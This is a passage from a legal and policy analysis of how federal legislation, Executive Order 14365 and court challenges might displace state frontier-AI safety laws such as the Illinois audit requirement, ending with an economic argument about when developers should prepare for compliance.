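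In a June 16 letter against the freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", Broadband Breakfast reported. The distinction between development and deployment makes their prediction plausible, because most rules about an AI product require some work before its release.

### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers

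The sponsors then broke up the draft, which might have needed approval from as many as eight committees. They moved the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Section 9 drops the freeze on laws about development. Instead, a state could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

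- disclosure about catastrophic risks, including test methods and results;
- outside audits, evaluations and verification related to those risks;
- reports to governments about safety incidents.

The audit category includes checks on whether a developer complied with any requirement related to catastrophic risk. It also includes any duty to give outsiders access to a model, its weights or its evaluation results. It covers the Illinois audit and would cover a future state law requiring external evaluation before release.

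Section 9 does not reach other parts of the state laws. It does not mention whistleblower protections, and the ownership details that New York and Illinois collect are not information about a model's risks. A savings clause preserves generally applicable laws, rules for companies that only deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and rules on what state governments buy.

The federal duties apply to companies that train models above 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer more broadly, as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Its incident category covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from a developer too small to have to file them under federal law. A court could avoid that result by relying on the category's heading, which refers to frontier AI.

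The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, Section 9, has no expiry date, and the sponsors' summary mentions none. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the clause would bind states until Congress repealed or amended it. Utah's Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in what Keith calls the proposed Frontier AI Act, but that provision comes from the June draft.

### What counts as a "new" obligation

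Preemption clauses often forbid states to enact or enforce certain laws, and that wording normally covers laws already enacted. Whether this clause does is uncertain because it uses the word "new". The sponsors evidently wanted to cover existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets. But a judge would have to apply the text, which does not define "new" and names no state law.

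The word could have at least four meanings. The table applies each to three audit or disclosure laws, assuming Congress passes the bill in 2027.

| Meaning of "new" | California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Illinois audit, due from January 2028 | A stricter state audit law passed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed after the federal act | Survives | Survives | Displaced |
| Taking effect after the federal act | Survives | Displaced | Displaced |
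| Going beyond the federal duties | Survives where it matches them | Survives where it matches them | Displaced where it goes further |
| Created by any state law aimed at developers | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |

"New" most naturally means passed after the federal act. Judges try to give every word some effect, and on the sponsors' reading the word would add little. The sponsors also replaced the June draft's "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" with "adopt or enforce", dropping "continue in effect", the phrase that most clearly covered existing laws. A discussion draft is weak evidence of what Congress intended, but the change helps the states.

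A practical argument supports the sponsors' reading. If existing laws survived, California, New York and Illinois would keep theirs and no other state could add its own, so the bill would preserve the patchwork it was meant to remove. A court might doubt that Congress wanted this, and so read "new" to mean duties that a state creates specifically for AI developers, as opposed to older duties that apply to everyone.

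The reading based on federal duties would help Illinois more than it first appears. The FRONTIER Act would require its own annual compliance audit, in words close to Illinois's, so the state audit would add little for many companies. For some others, it would be an entirely new duty. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large in Illinois but fall below the federal threshold of $1 billion in spending. Illinois might then be unable to audit that developer, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require an audit of it either.

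The Illinois audit requirement is more exposed to preemption than SB 53 because it does not bind until 2028. Opponents could argue that this makes it a new duty, even though Illinois passed it in 2026. Any extra reporting rule that New York's AI office adopted after the federal act would be even more vulnerable, because it would be new in both date and effect.

The sponsors could settle this by adding either "enacted before or after this Act" or "enacted after this Act" to the clause. If the bill passed in its July form, developers would probably have to keep preparing for the Illinois audit while courts decided whether the clause covers laws enacted before the Act.

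### Preemption without federal duties

Section 9 could also outlast the federal duties that justify it. If Congress enacts the bill, a company could persuade a court that the disclosure rules violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate hate speech and similar content. If the court struck down only the federal disclosure rules, section 9 could still stop states from imposing their own, leaving no disclosure rules in force.

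Courts normally remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest, if the rest can operate alone and Congress would have wanted it to. An ordinary severability clause, like the one in Blackburn's bill, reinforces that approach, so adding one to the FRONTIER Act would make it more likely that preemption survives after a court blocks the federal duties. To prevent that, the sponsors would need a clause that ends preemption in any area where a court blocks those duties. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act contains neither kind of clause.

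Even without such a clause, a state could argue that if a court removed the federal disclosure rules, the act would no longer occupy disclosure and Congress would not have wanted preemption to continue. The argument relies on a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, which says section 9 matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". It is a sensible argument, but Congress would never have voted on that summary.

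The objection is also weaker for disclosure than for audits. California's disclosure rules resemble the federal ones, so a court that found the federal rules unconstitutional would probably reject California's as well, and states would lose little from preemption. They would lose more if a court struck down the federal duties over a purely federal defect. For instance, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the official who would license verifiers. A company might argue that the Constitution requires Senate confirmation for such a powerful post, an objection that would not apply to the Illinois audit.

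A shorter gap could open without any lawsuit. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would ordinarily take effect the day the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first federal audit. On the sponsors' reading of "new", California could stop enforcing its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones began. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties start.

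### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and the worst harm it could do would cross state borders. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but told the December panel in Washington that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal statute could also create nationwide powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also let state attorneys general enforce many of the federal duties alongside the Justice Department.

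Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued on the same panel that conflicting state rules are hardest on smaller businesses and could push some services out of states where compliance becomes too difficult. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

That figure is of little use for judging frontier audits. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the calculation depends on the trade group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The audit duty affects only a few very large companies, so removing it would be unlikely to make ordinary businesses adopt AI noticeably sooner.

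### The case for state authority

States can amend their frontier laws quickly as the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. This objection applies more strongly to a clause with no expiry date, because Congress might not revisit the subject for much longer than three years.

Federal duties could also shrink after Congress had displaced the state ones. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but an administration that disliked regulation could judge that fewer developers presented such a risk. Section 9 would then prevent states from covering the developers that were no longer covered federally.

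Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. According to Keith, Butler thinks ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct clash between state and federal rules. States could exceed the national standard but not weaken it, so companies would still face some variation between states.

Much of this dispute is about whether state duties conflict. Schruers's best example comes from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The frontier laws have no comparable conflict so far. Their wording is so similar that one careful framework could satisfy all three states, and no other state requires an audit that could conflict with Illinois's. The case for a ceiling on audits therefore depends on laws that other states might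 pass later.

### Trahan's floor and the 2026 election

Trahan's November 19 outline would make section 9 a federal minimum that states could exceed. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues write that her rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering proceeding without him.

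A floor would remove most of the dispute over the word "new", but it would raise the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". The result could depend on whether judges compare whole laws or single duties. California's law as a whole might be weaker than the federal bill because it requires no audit, even if one of its disclosure rules were stricter. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, so it was not yet clear which comparison she intended.

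The election made a ceiling harder to pass. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and Representative Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker in January. Supporters of a ceiling will need Democratic votes in both chambers, and some may be available. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as sponsors of the July bill, and the Democrats signed on when it still barred states from imposing stronger duties. But with control of the House, Democrats can ask for much more in return for their votes.

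Democrats could not enact a federal floor with the same numbers. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster and far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump has fought state AI laws for a year and would have little reason to sign a bill that protects the strictest of them. A new Congress could therefore have a majority that favours stronger federal rules and still pass no preemption statute of any kind in 2027.

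In September, Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said the pieces of the original package could be recombined for a House vote in December, Saxena reported. By late November, attention had moved to the next Congress. Any bill not enacted by January 3, 2027 expires with the current Congress, so Trahan or Obernolte would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Neither Fiefia nor Butler was counting on a comprehensive federal law before the last weeks of 2027.

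The year-end defence bill is the remaining route in 2026. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add AI provisions to it, but these concern exports of advanced chips to China, which both House leaders want to restrict, and would not displace state safety laws. Supporters of preemption could still add it before Congress passes the final text, but they would need Senate Democrats to accept a federal ceiling on state rules weeks before their party takes control.

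State elections may change the bargaining further. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah. If several states pass audit laws with incompatible rules in 2027, Schruers's argument will strengthen and developers will have more reason to accept demanding federal duties in exchange for a ceiling on state requirements. At the September conference that Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

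A federal statute's effect on the Illinois audit requirement depends as much on when it passes as on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Congress would have to pass it by the end of 2027 to stop the requirement before it begins, and the election has made that less likely. A statute passed in 2028 or 2029 could still end the requirement, but companies would already have paid for the first round of audits.

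## Executive action against state AI laws and its legal limits

Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A year later, no agency or court had displaced a state AI law because of it, but under federal pressure Colorado had replaced its AI Act with a narrower one and a frontier safety bill in Utah had died. Developers assessing whether the Illinois audit duty will survive until 2028 therefore have to consider whether Illinois might back down, as well as whether it might lose in court.

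### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president can use an executive order to announce policy and direct agencies, but generally cannot use one to preempt state law. An executive order is neither a statute nor a treaty, so the Supremacy Clause does not ordinarily give it priority over state law. Agency regulations can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them.

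Presidential policy has occasionally displaced state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had reached with European governments. The administration could try a similar argument, since the order describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries. But an audit of a company's safety records does not obviously interfere with any international agreement. In 2008 the Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though the president issued it to carry out an international court's judgment.

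The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), relies instead on five instruments, each with its own timetable.

| Instrument | Deadline | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; now part of a larger body |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, with no sign of publication since |
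| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still missing at the end of September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not due until the list appears |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1, not final by late November |

A leaked draft of the order criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative, but the signed order criticises only Colorado's law by name. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53.

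### The Justice Department and the Colorado suit

The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo from the Attorney General, gave the new task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The task force could argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful. The president can assign lawyers to this work but cannot create a legal claim for them. Bullock expected the lawyers to find few good targets, because a company facing a costly duty that federal regulations plausibly preempted could already have sued, and he knew of none that had.

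The department's first opportunity came in Colorado, whose 2024 act was quite different from the frontier laws. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

On April 9, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the company brought six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act would make developers give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports that the company also argued that an AI model is protected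 expression.

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act on April 24, under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the United States intervene in any equal protection case the Attorney General certifies as having general public importance. Its complaint argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by demographic group to avoid liability. The department probably could not use this provision against the Illinois audit duty, which does not treat people differently by race or sex. It would have to bring its own suit or ask a judge's permission to join someone else's. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, suggests that the Colorado intervention could still encourage challenges to other state AI laws.

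The parties soon agreed to pause the case. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from investigating or bringing enforcement actions over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covered any replacement law that the legislature passed that session. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It focuses on automated decisions with important consequences for people, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

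xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts rules under the new law to request the injunction. By November 16 the docket showed no request and no ruling on any of the claims. The agreed pause therefore still protected companies from enforcement of the new law, and its wording was not limited to xAI.

The suit probably made Colorado more eager to change its law, but the state already had reasons to do so. Governor Polis, a Democrat, had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and Bullock says he supported broad federal preemption to get rid of the act. Illinois's governor has shown no comparable regret about SB 315.

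No suit against SB 315 appears in news coverage up to December 2026. The evidence on whether anyone has sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act is less complete. Broadband Breakfast reviewed a year of federal action on November 29. It mentioned only the suits against Colorado and was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling.

By then the Justice Department had absorbed the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. The Attorney General set up the new body in a memo dated October 13, and the department announced it on November 5. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as MeriTalk (2026) explains. The new task force still challenges state laws, which was the old one's only job, but it also coordinates criminal cases, investigations of foreign misuse and guidance on compliance. Its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division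 and the civil side of the department.

This could leave less time for suing states, but the department has not abandoned the idea. According to the National Law Review (2026), the memo preserves the earlier task force's work and has the new body coordinate the department's "affirmative civil litigation" on AI, meaning lawsuits the department files.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

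The order required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. The evaluation had to cover at least laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include all three frontier laws. Listing a law would not invalidate it, but the state could lose federal money and possibly face a lawsuit.

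Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the list was more than a month late. This has delayed the rest of the plan, because the broadband conditions depend on the list and the FCC's 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes it.

The order would make listed states ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program, a $42.45 billion fund for high-speed internet. These funds pay for things other than building networks, such as job training and telehealth. About $21 billion of the program's budget remained in September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The Commerce agency that runs the program released some of it that month for more construction but postponed its guidance on other uses. The agency will also have to name the states barred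 over their AI laws in that guidance.

By September 30, six senators from both parties were pressing for the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The list might also be politically difficult to publish, since states whose senators helped create the program could lose money as a result.

Illinois has less at stake than many states. The administration approved $831 million of the state's $1.04 billion allocation for construction, leaving about $209 million (Clark, *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*). New Hampshire, a much smaller state, received only $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left. The threat is therefore likely to have more influence on a small state considering its first AI law than on Illinois.

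It is unclear whether the administration could legally withhold the money. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD funds among the states and did not authorise the agency to use them for unrelated policy goals. In the order, the administration tries to connect AI regulation to BEAD by claiming that differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, but Bullock finds this hard to take seriously. An Illinois audit of a frontier developer would have no obvious effect on a company laying cable.

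States won a similar case in November 2025 against the Transportation Department, which had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island held that the requirement exceeded the department's powers, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending conditions. A BEAD case would be harder because the BEAD statute exempts the agency's decisions from the usual rule against arbitrary action, and suits under the statute can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A state could try to avoid that standard by arguing that the agency had no authority under the statute. Bullock gives states a decent chance of winning, but even a successful suit could delay the money for years.

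The order also covers other discretionary grants but sets no deadline for them. It directs agencies to consider requiring states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving a grant. If Illinois signed such an agreement, the audit duty would remain law, but the Attorney General, who alone can seek the main penalties, would have promised not to enforce it.

A dispute over California's internet rules suggests how a state might respond. The state had until November 1, 2026 to accept a $1.42 billion BEAD construction grant. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that accepting it would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money but disputed the conditions, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). It said it still wanted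 to enforce rules such as net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. If Illinois did the same over AI, developers would face a further dispute about whether the state could enforce the audit duty.

### What the FCC and the FTC could do

The order asks the FCC to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would threaten the frontier laws more directly than anything else in the order, if the agency had the power to adopt it.

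The FCC almost certainly lacks the authority to preempt state AI laws. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. The FCC has tried to stretch its powers before, often unsuccessfully. Courts have since stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and they now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preempting state AI laws, who called the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

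Even a valid FCC standard might not preempt the Illinois audit requirement. A developer could both file the federal report and hire an auditor, so Illinois could argue that the two duties do not conflict. To preempt the audit requirement, the FCC would need either the power to forbid additional state requirements or a convincing argument that audits obstruct the purpose of its rule.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the policy statement the FTC proposed in July, a company could violate Section 5 by steering its AI system towards objectives it has not disclosed to users. The FTC reasons that federal law would preempt a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers, because the two conflict.

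The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's AI Act as an example in its announcement because the act appeared to push companies to alter their models' output. But Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier, and Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the federal proposal centred on rules the state had already repealed.

Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* notes that the statement is guidance rather than a rule. It therefore could not preempt state law even in its final form. A company could cite it in court, but a judge would decide independently whether a state law conflicts with the FTC Act. Bullock found no earlier case of the FTC using the Act's ban on deception to displace a state consumer protection or civil rights law.

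The FTC's reasoning is also weak. EPIC (2026) told the agency that it had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone. A company can usually avoid deceiving its users by telling them what its system does, and a state law that allows this does not force the company to break federal law. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption worried about the proposal's effect on free speech or thought it might not work.

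The FTC's argument barely applies to the Illinois audit, which does not require a model to answer any question differently. The FTC might object that the law makes developers keep the promises in their frameworks, including promises to block requests for help with biological weapons. But a refusal is not a false answer, and a developer that publishes its framework has already disclosed that its model will refuse such requests.

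### How the Illinois audit would fare in court

Without a new federal statute, a challenger to Illinois's law would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. Showing that the law conflicts with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework would not be enough, because a policy goal is not federal law. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not change that.

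A challenger could instead invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce and use to strike down some state laws that interfere with that commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court held that a state law is not normally invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. The rule is mainly aimed at laws that deliberately favour a state's own businesses over out-of-state competitors.

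Illinois's audit duty applies equally to developers from any state. In practice it may fall almost entirely on companies based elsewhere, but that does not make it discriminatory. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running petrol stations, even though Maryland had no refiners.

The challenger's better option is *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws such as the RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment for state legislatures, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from the Arizona cantaloupe-packing rule it struck down.

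The *Pike* test is still available after *Ross*, and four justices would have let the pork producers proceed with a *Pike* claim. A developer could point out that Illinois would be auditing work done mostly in California, and that opening its security arrangements to outsiders is costly and risky. But the duty covers only a few very large companies, and no other state yet requires a conflicting audit. The burden would look much heavier if ten states each required an audit to a different standard.

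The strongest argument looks like a First Amendment challenge, especially to the law's publication requirements. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. It has been more suspicious of laws that make companies take a position on a disputed subject. A developer could argue that the framework requirement forces it to publish opinions about which AI risks are catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable. It could cite the 2024 appeals court ruling against California's reporting rules for social media companies, although that ruling does not bind federal courts in Illinois or New York.

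Illinois could respond that it requires a developer to describe its own policies and follow them, but does not dictate what the developer must think about these risks. Many of the facts in an audit are also ordinary, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised. Public companies have published audited accounts for decades, so a requirement to publish an auditor's findings is not unusual in itself.

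A court might also treat the parts of the audit duty differently, because hiring an auditor and opening the files to it involve little speech by the developer compared with publishing a summary and a redacted report. If a court struck down only the publication requirement, the developer would still have to undergo the audit. A ruling against the framework requirement is the main threat to the audit, because the auditor would then have much less to check.

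Illinois would probably defeat a Commerce Clause challenge and has a good chance of defeating a First Amendment one, but no court had ruled on either question for a frontier safety law by December 2026.

### How a threat can change a law without a court

Utah's HB 286 did not become law, so it never reached a court. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for some popular chatbots, a child protection plan. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill was milder than the law Illinois later passed because it did not require an independent audit.

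On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, calling the bill "unfixable" and saying it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but it could still discourage Republican senators from opposing a Republican president. Many bills die in a second chamber, and other factors may have contributed, but the letter is the explanation that best fits the timing.

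The result in Utah may not last. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, beat a sitting senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote and is now a senator-elect. He could introduce a similar bill in the Senate, where HB 286 died. His victory suggests that Republican voters did not punish him for defying the White House.

Federal pressure has worked less well on states governed by Democrats. New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July, seven months after the order. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed with bipartisan support and some backing from industry, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Colorado is the exception among Democratic states, but its governor already wanted a different law.

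A developer estimating whether a duty will survive may therefore learn more from the state's commitment to the law than from the merits of the federal legal theories. A duty is at greater risk where the governor regrets it, the state badly needs the threatened money, or the president's party controls the legislature. None of these clearly applies to Illinois. Bills that have not yet passed are at higher risk, because a state can drop them without defending or repealing a law.

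### What a company owes while the dispute continues

A state AI law stays enforceable until a court blocks it or Congress preempts it, as ZwillGen advised companies in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) a week after the order. The state can also repeal the law or agree not to enforce it. A Commerce listing, an FTC policy statement or a newly filed lawsuit does not excuse a developer from publishing its framework or, from 2028, having an audit.

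In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not part of a case. So if one developer won an injunction against the Illinois audit requirement, the others would probably still have to hire auditors or bring their own suits. A Justice Department victory might protect all of them, since the department could ask the court to stop Illinois from enforcing the requirement against anyone.

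If a higher court reverses a preliminary injunction, the state might also seek penalties for what the company that won it did while it was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a case about an Illinois law on company takeovers, the justices disagreed about whether a state can do this and left the question open. The Colorado agreement avoided the problem by expressly covering violations during the pause. A developer that challenges the Illinois audit would want the same promise in writing before it stopped preparing for the audit.

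Whether penalties for earlier breaches survive depends on whether the law is struck down or repealed. If a court rules that the audit duty was unconstitutional from the start, Illinois generally could not punish a company for ignoring it. If the state repeals a valid law, it may still be able to collect penalties for earlier breaches, because states often have general statutes that preserve those penalties.

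Displacement by Congress is harder to predict. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), civil rights demonstrators had been convicted of trespass for sitting at segregated lunch counters. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act while their cases were on appeal, and the Supreme Court held that the Act ended the prosecutions, even though the sit-ins had happened before it became law.

If Congress preempted Illinois's audit requirement while the state was suing a developer for missing an audit, the developer could cite *Hamm*. But the Civil Rights Act had turned the demonstrators' conduct from a crime into a right, and a preemption statute would not give companies a right to have skipped an audit. *Hamm* also concerned criminal convictions, whereas Illinois would be seeking a civil penalty. Courts usually presume that new statutes do not change the legal consequences of past conduct, which would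 help Illinois.

Whether a state could still collect penalties for breaches that predate federal preemption could depend on the wording of the federal statute. The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" the duties it covers. If that clause covered the Illinois audit, a company could argue that collecting a penalty for an earlier breach counts as enforcement and is therefore barred. Congress could instead preserve penalties for breaches before a certain date. Until Congress acts, a developer that skips a required audit because it expects preemption risks owing the penalty, either because Congress never preempts the requirement or because it does so but preserves penalties for earlier breaches.

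## How doubt about a law's survival changes the value of preparing early

A developer can intend to obey the Illinois audit law and still delay preparing for it, because whatever it spends early may be wasted if Congress or a court removes the duty during 2027. Economists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly about factories and machines. Their work supports waiting only under certain conditions, which the Illinois audit partly meets.

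### The argument for delay

The argument has three premises:

1. The company cannot recover what it spends on preparing.
2. It will learn whether the duty survives before the duty falls due.
3. If it waits and the duty survives, it can still prepare, at a higher price.

If all three conditions hold, the company should wait when it expects to save more by learning the outcome than it expects to lose by preparing late. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting, meaning the gain from delaying an unrecoverable cost until the company knows whether it has to pay.

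In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), Ben Bernanke used these premises to explain why business investment swings so sharply. He imagined a firm with a single project that it cannot undo. In each period the firm either commits or waits. Waiting brings new information but makes the project more expensive, and after a final date the project is no longer worth having. Bernanke's 1980 working paper concludes that the firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

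Only bad news counts in this rule, because good news would confirm the firm's decision to invest. A project's average return is therefore a poor guide to when to start it. A firm may do well to defer a project with a large expected return and immediately start one with a small return. For an AI developer, the bad news would be a federal law that displaced the audit duty just after the developer had paid to prepare for it.

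The rule also limits the argument for delay. Bernanke points out that doubt does not affect the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon, because a firm would learn nothing by waiting.

His main example is an economy that imports energy, just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which earn a lot if the cartel collapses and little if it lasts, or energy-saving machines, which earn a moderate amount either way. Either kind would earn more than idle money, but investors may sensibly build neither for a while, for fear of choosing the wrong one. The longer the cartel lasts, the more they expect it to last, until they all invest in energy-saving machines at about the same time.

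State AI laws have followed a similar course. Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on them in July 2025 and left preemption out of that year's defence bill. Both decisions gave developers more reason to expect the laws to last. If developers all reach that conclusion in the same month, they will all start looking for auditors at once.

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), extended this approach into a general theory of how firms invest. The theory applies here because it covers hiring as well as equipment, and most of a developer's preparation is people's time. It treats the chance to invest like a financial option, a right to buy something later at a known price. A firm that invests today gives up that right, so the project has to be worth at least its cost plus the value of the right.

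### When doubt speeds investment up

More doubt does not always mean more delay. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compared tax policy that drifts continuously in small random steps, as a share price does, with tax policy that stays fixed for a time and then jumps. They found that with jumps, firms could invest sooner as the uncertainty grew.

For example, a firm that expects Congress to abolish a tax credit for new equipment has a reason to buy the equipment while the credit lasts.

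Federal preemption would also come as a jump, since a state duty is fully enforceable until a statute or an injunction stops it. But the firm in the tax example hurries to collect a benefit before it disappears, and Illinois offers developers no reward for an early audit. If Congress displaced the duty, a developer would lose nothing by having waited. So Hassett and Metcalf's result does not show that the threat of preemption makes developers prepare sooner.

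It applies better to the possibility of a sudden new duty. Representative Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act include federal audits of AI systems that help build new models. Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory, Doug Fiefia told the December panel that Keith covered. Illinois generally took the more robust version when it chose between the California and New York versions of a provision, according to DLA Piper (2026). A developer that considers only whether the Illinois duty will disappear may overlook the chance of facing a stricter one at short notice.

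### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. They could stand for millions of dollars or months of senior staff time. Suppose a company has reached the last date it can start preparing and still be ready on time. Before that date it loses nothing by waiting, so it has no decision to make.

Suppose preparing now for a state testing duty costs a company 10, and preparing late costs 20 because the company has to rush, may pay penalties and may have to delay a launch. The duty survives with probability p. If the company waits, it pays 20 if the duty survives and nothing if it doesn't, so waiting costs 20p on average. Preparing now is cheaper when 20p is more than 10, that is, when p is above 0.5.

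Bernanke's reasoning gives the same answer. Waiting costs the company an extra 10 if the duty survives, and preparing now wastes 10 if the duty is displaced, so the expected losses are equal when the two outcomes are equally likely.

The threshold is the cost of preparing now divided by the cost of preparing late. If preparing late cost 15, the company would need p to be above 0.67 to justify preparing now. If it cost 40, a p of 0.25 would be enough. A developer with an accurate view of Congress could therefore still make the wrong choice if it misjudged the cost of preparing late.

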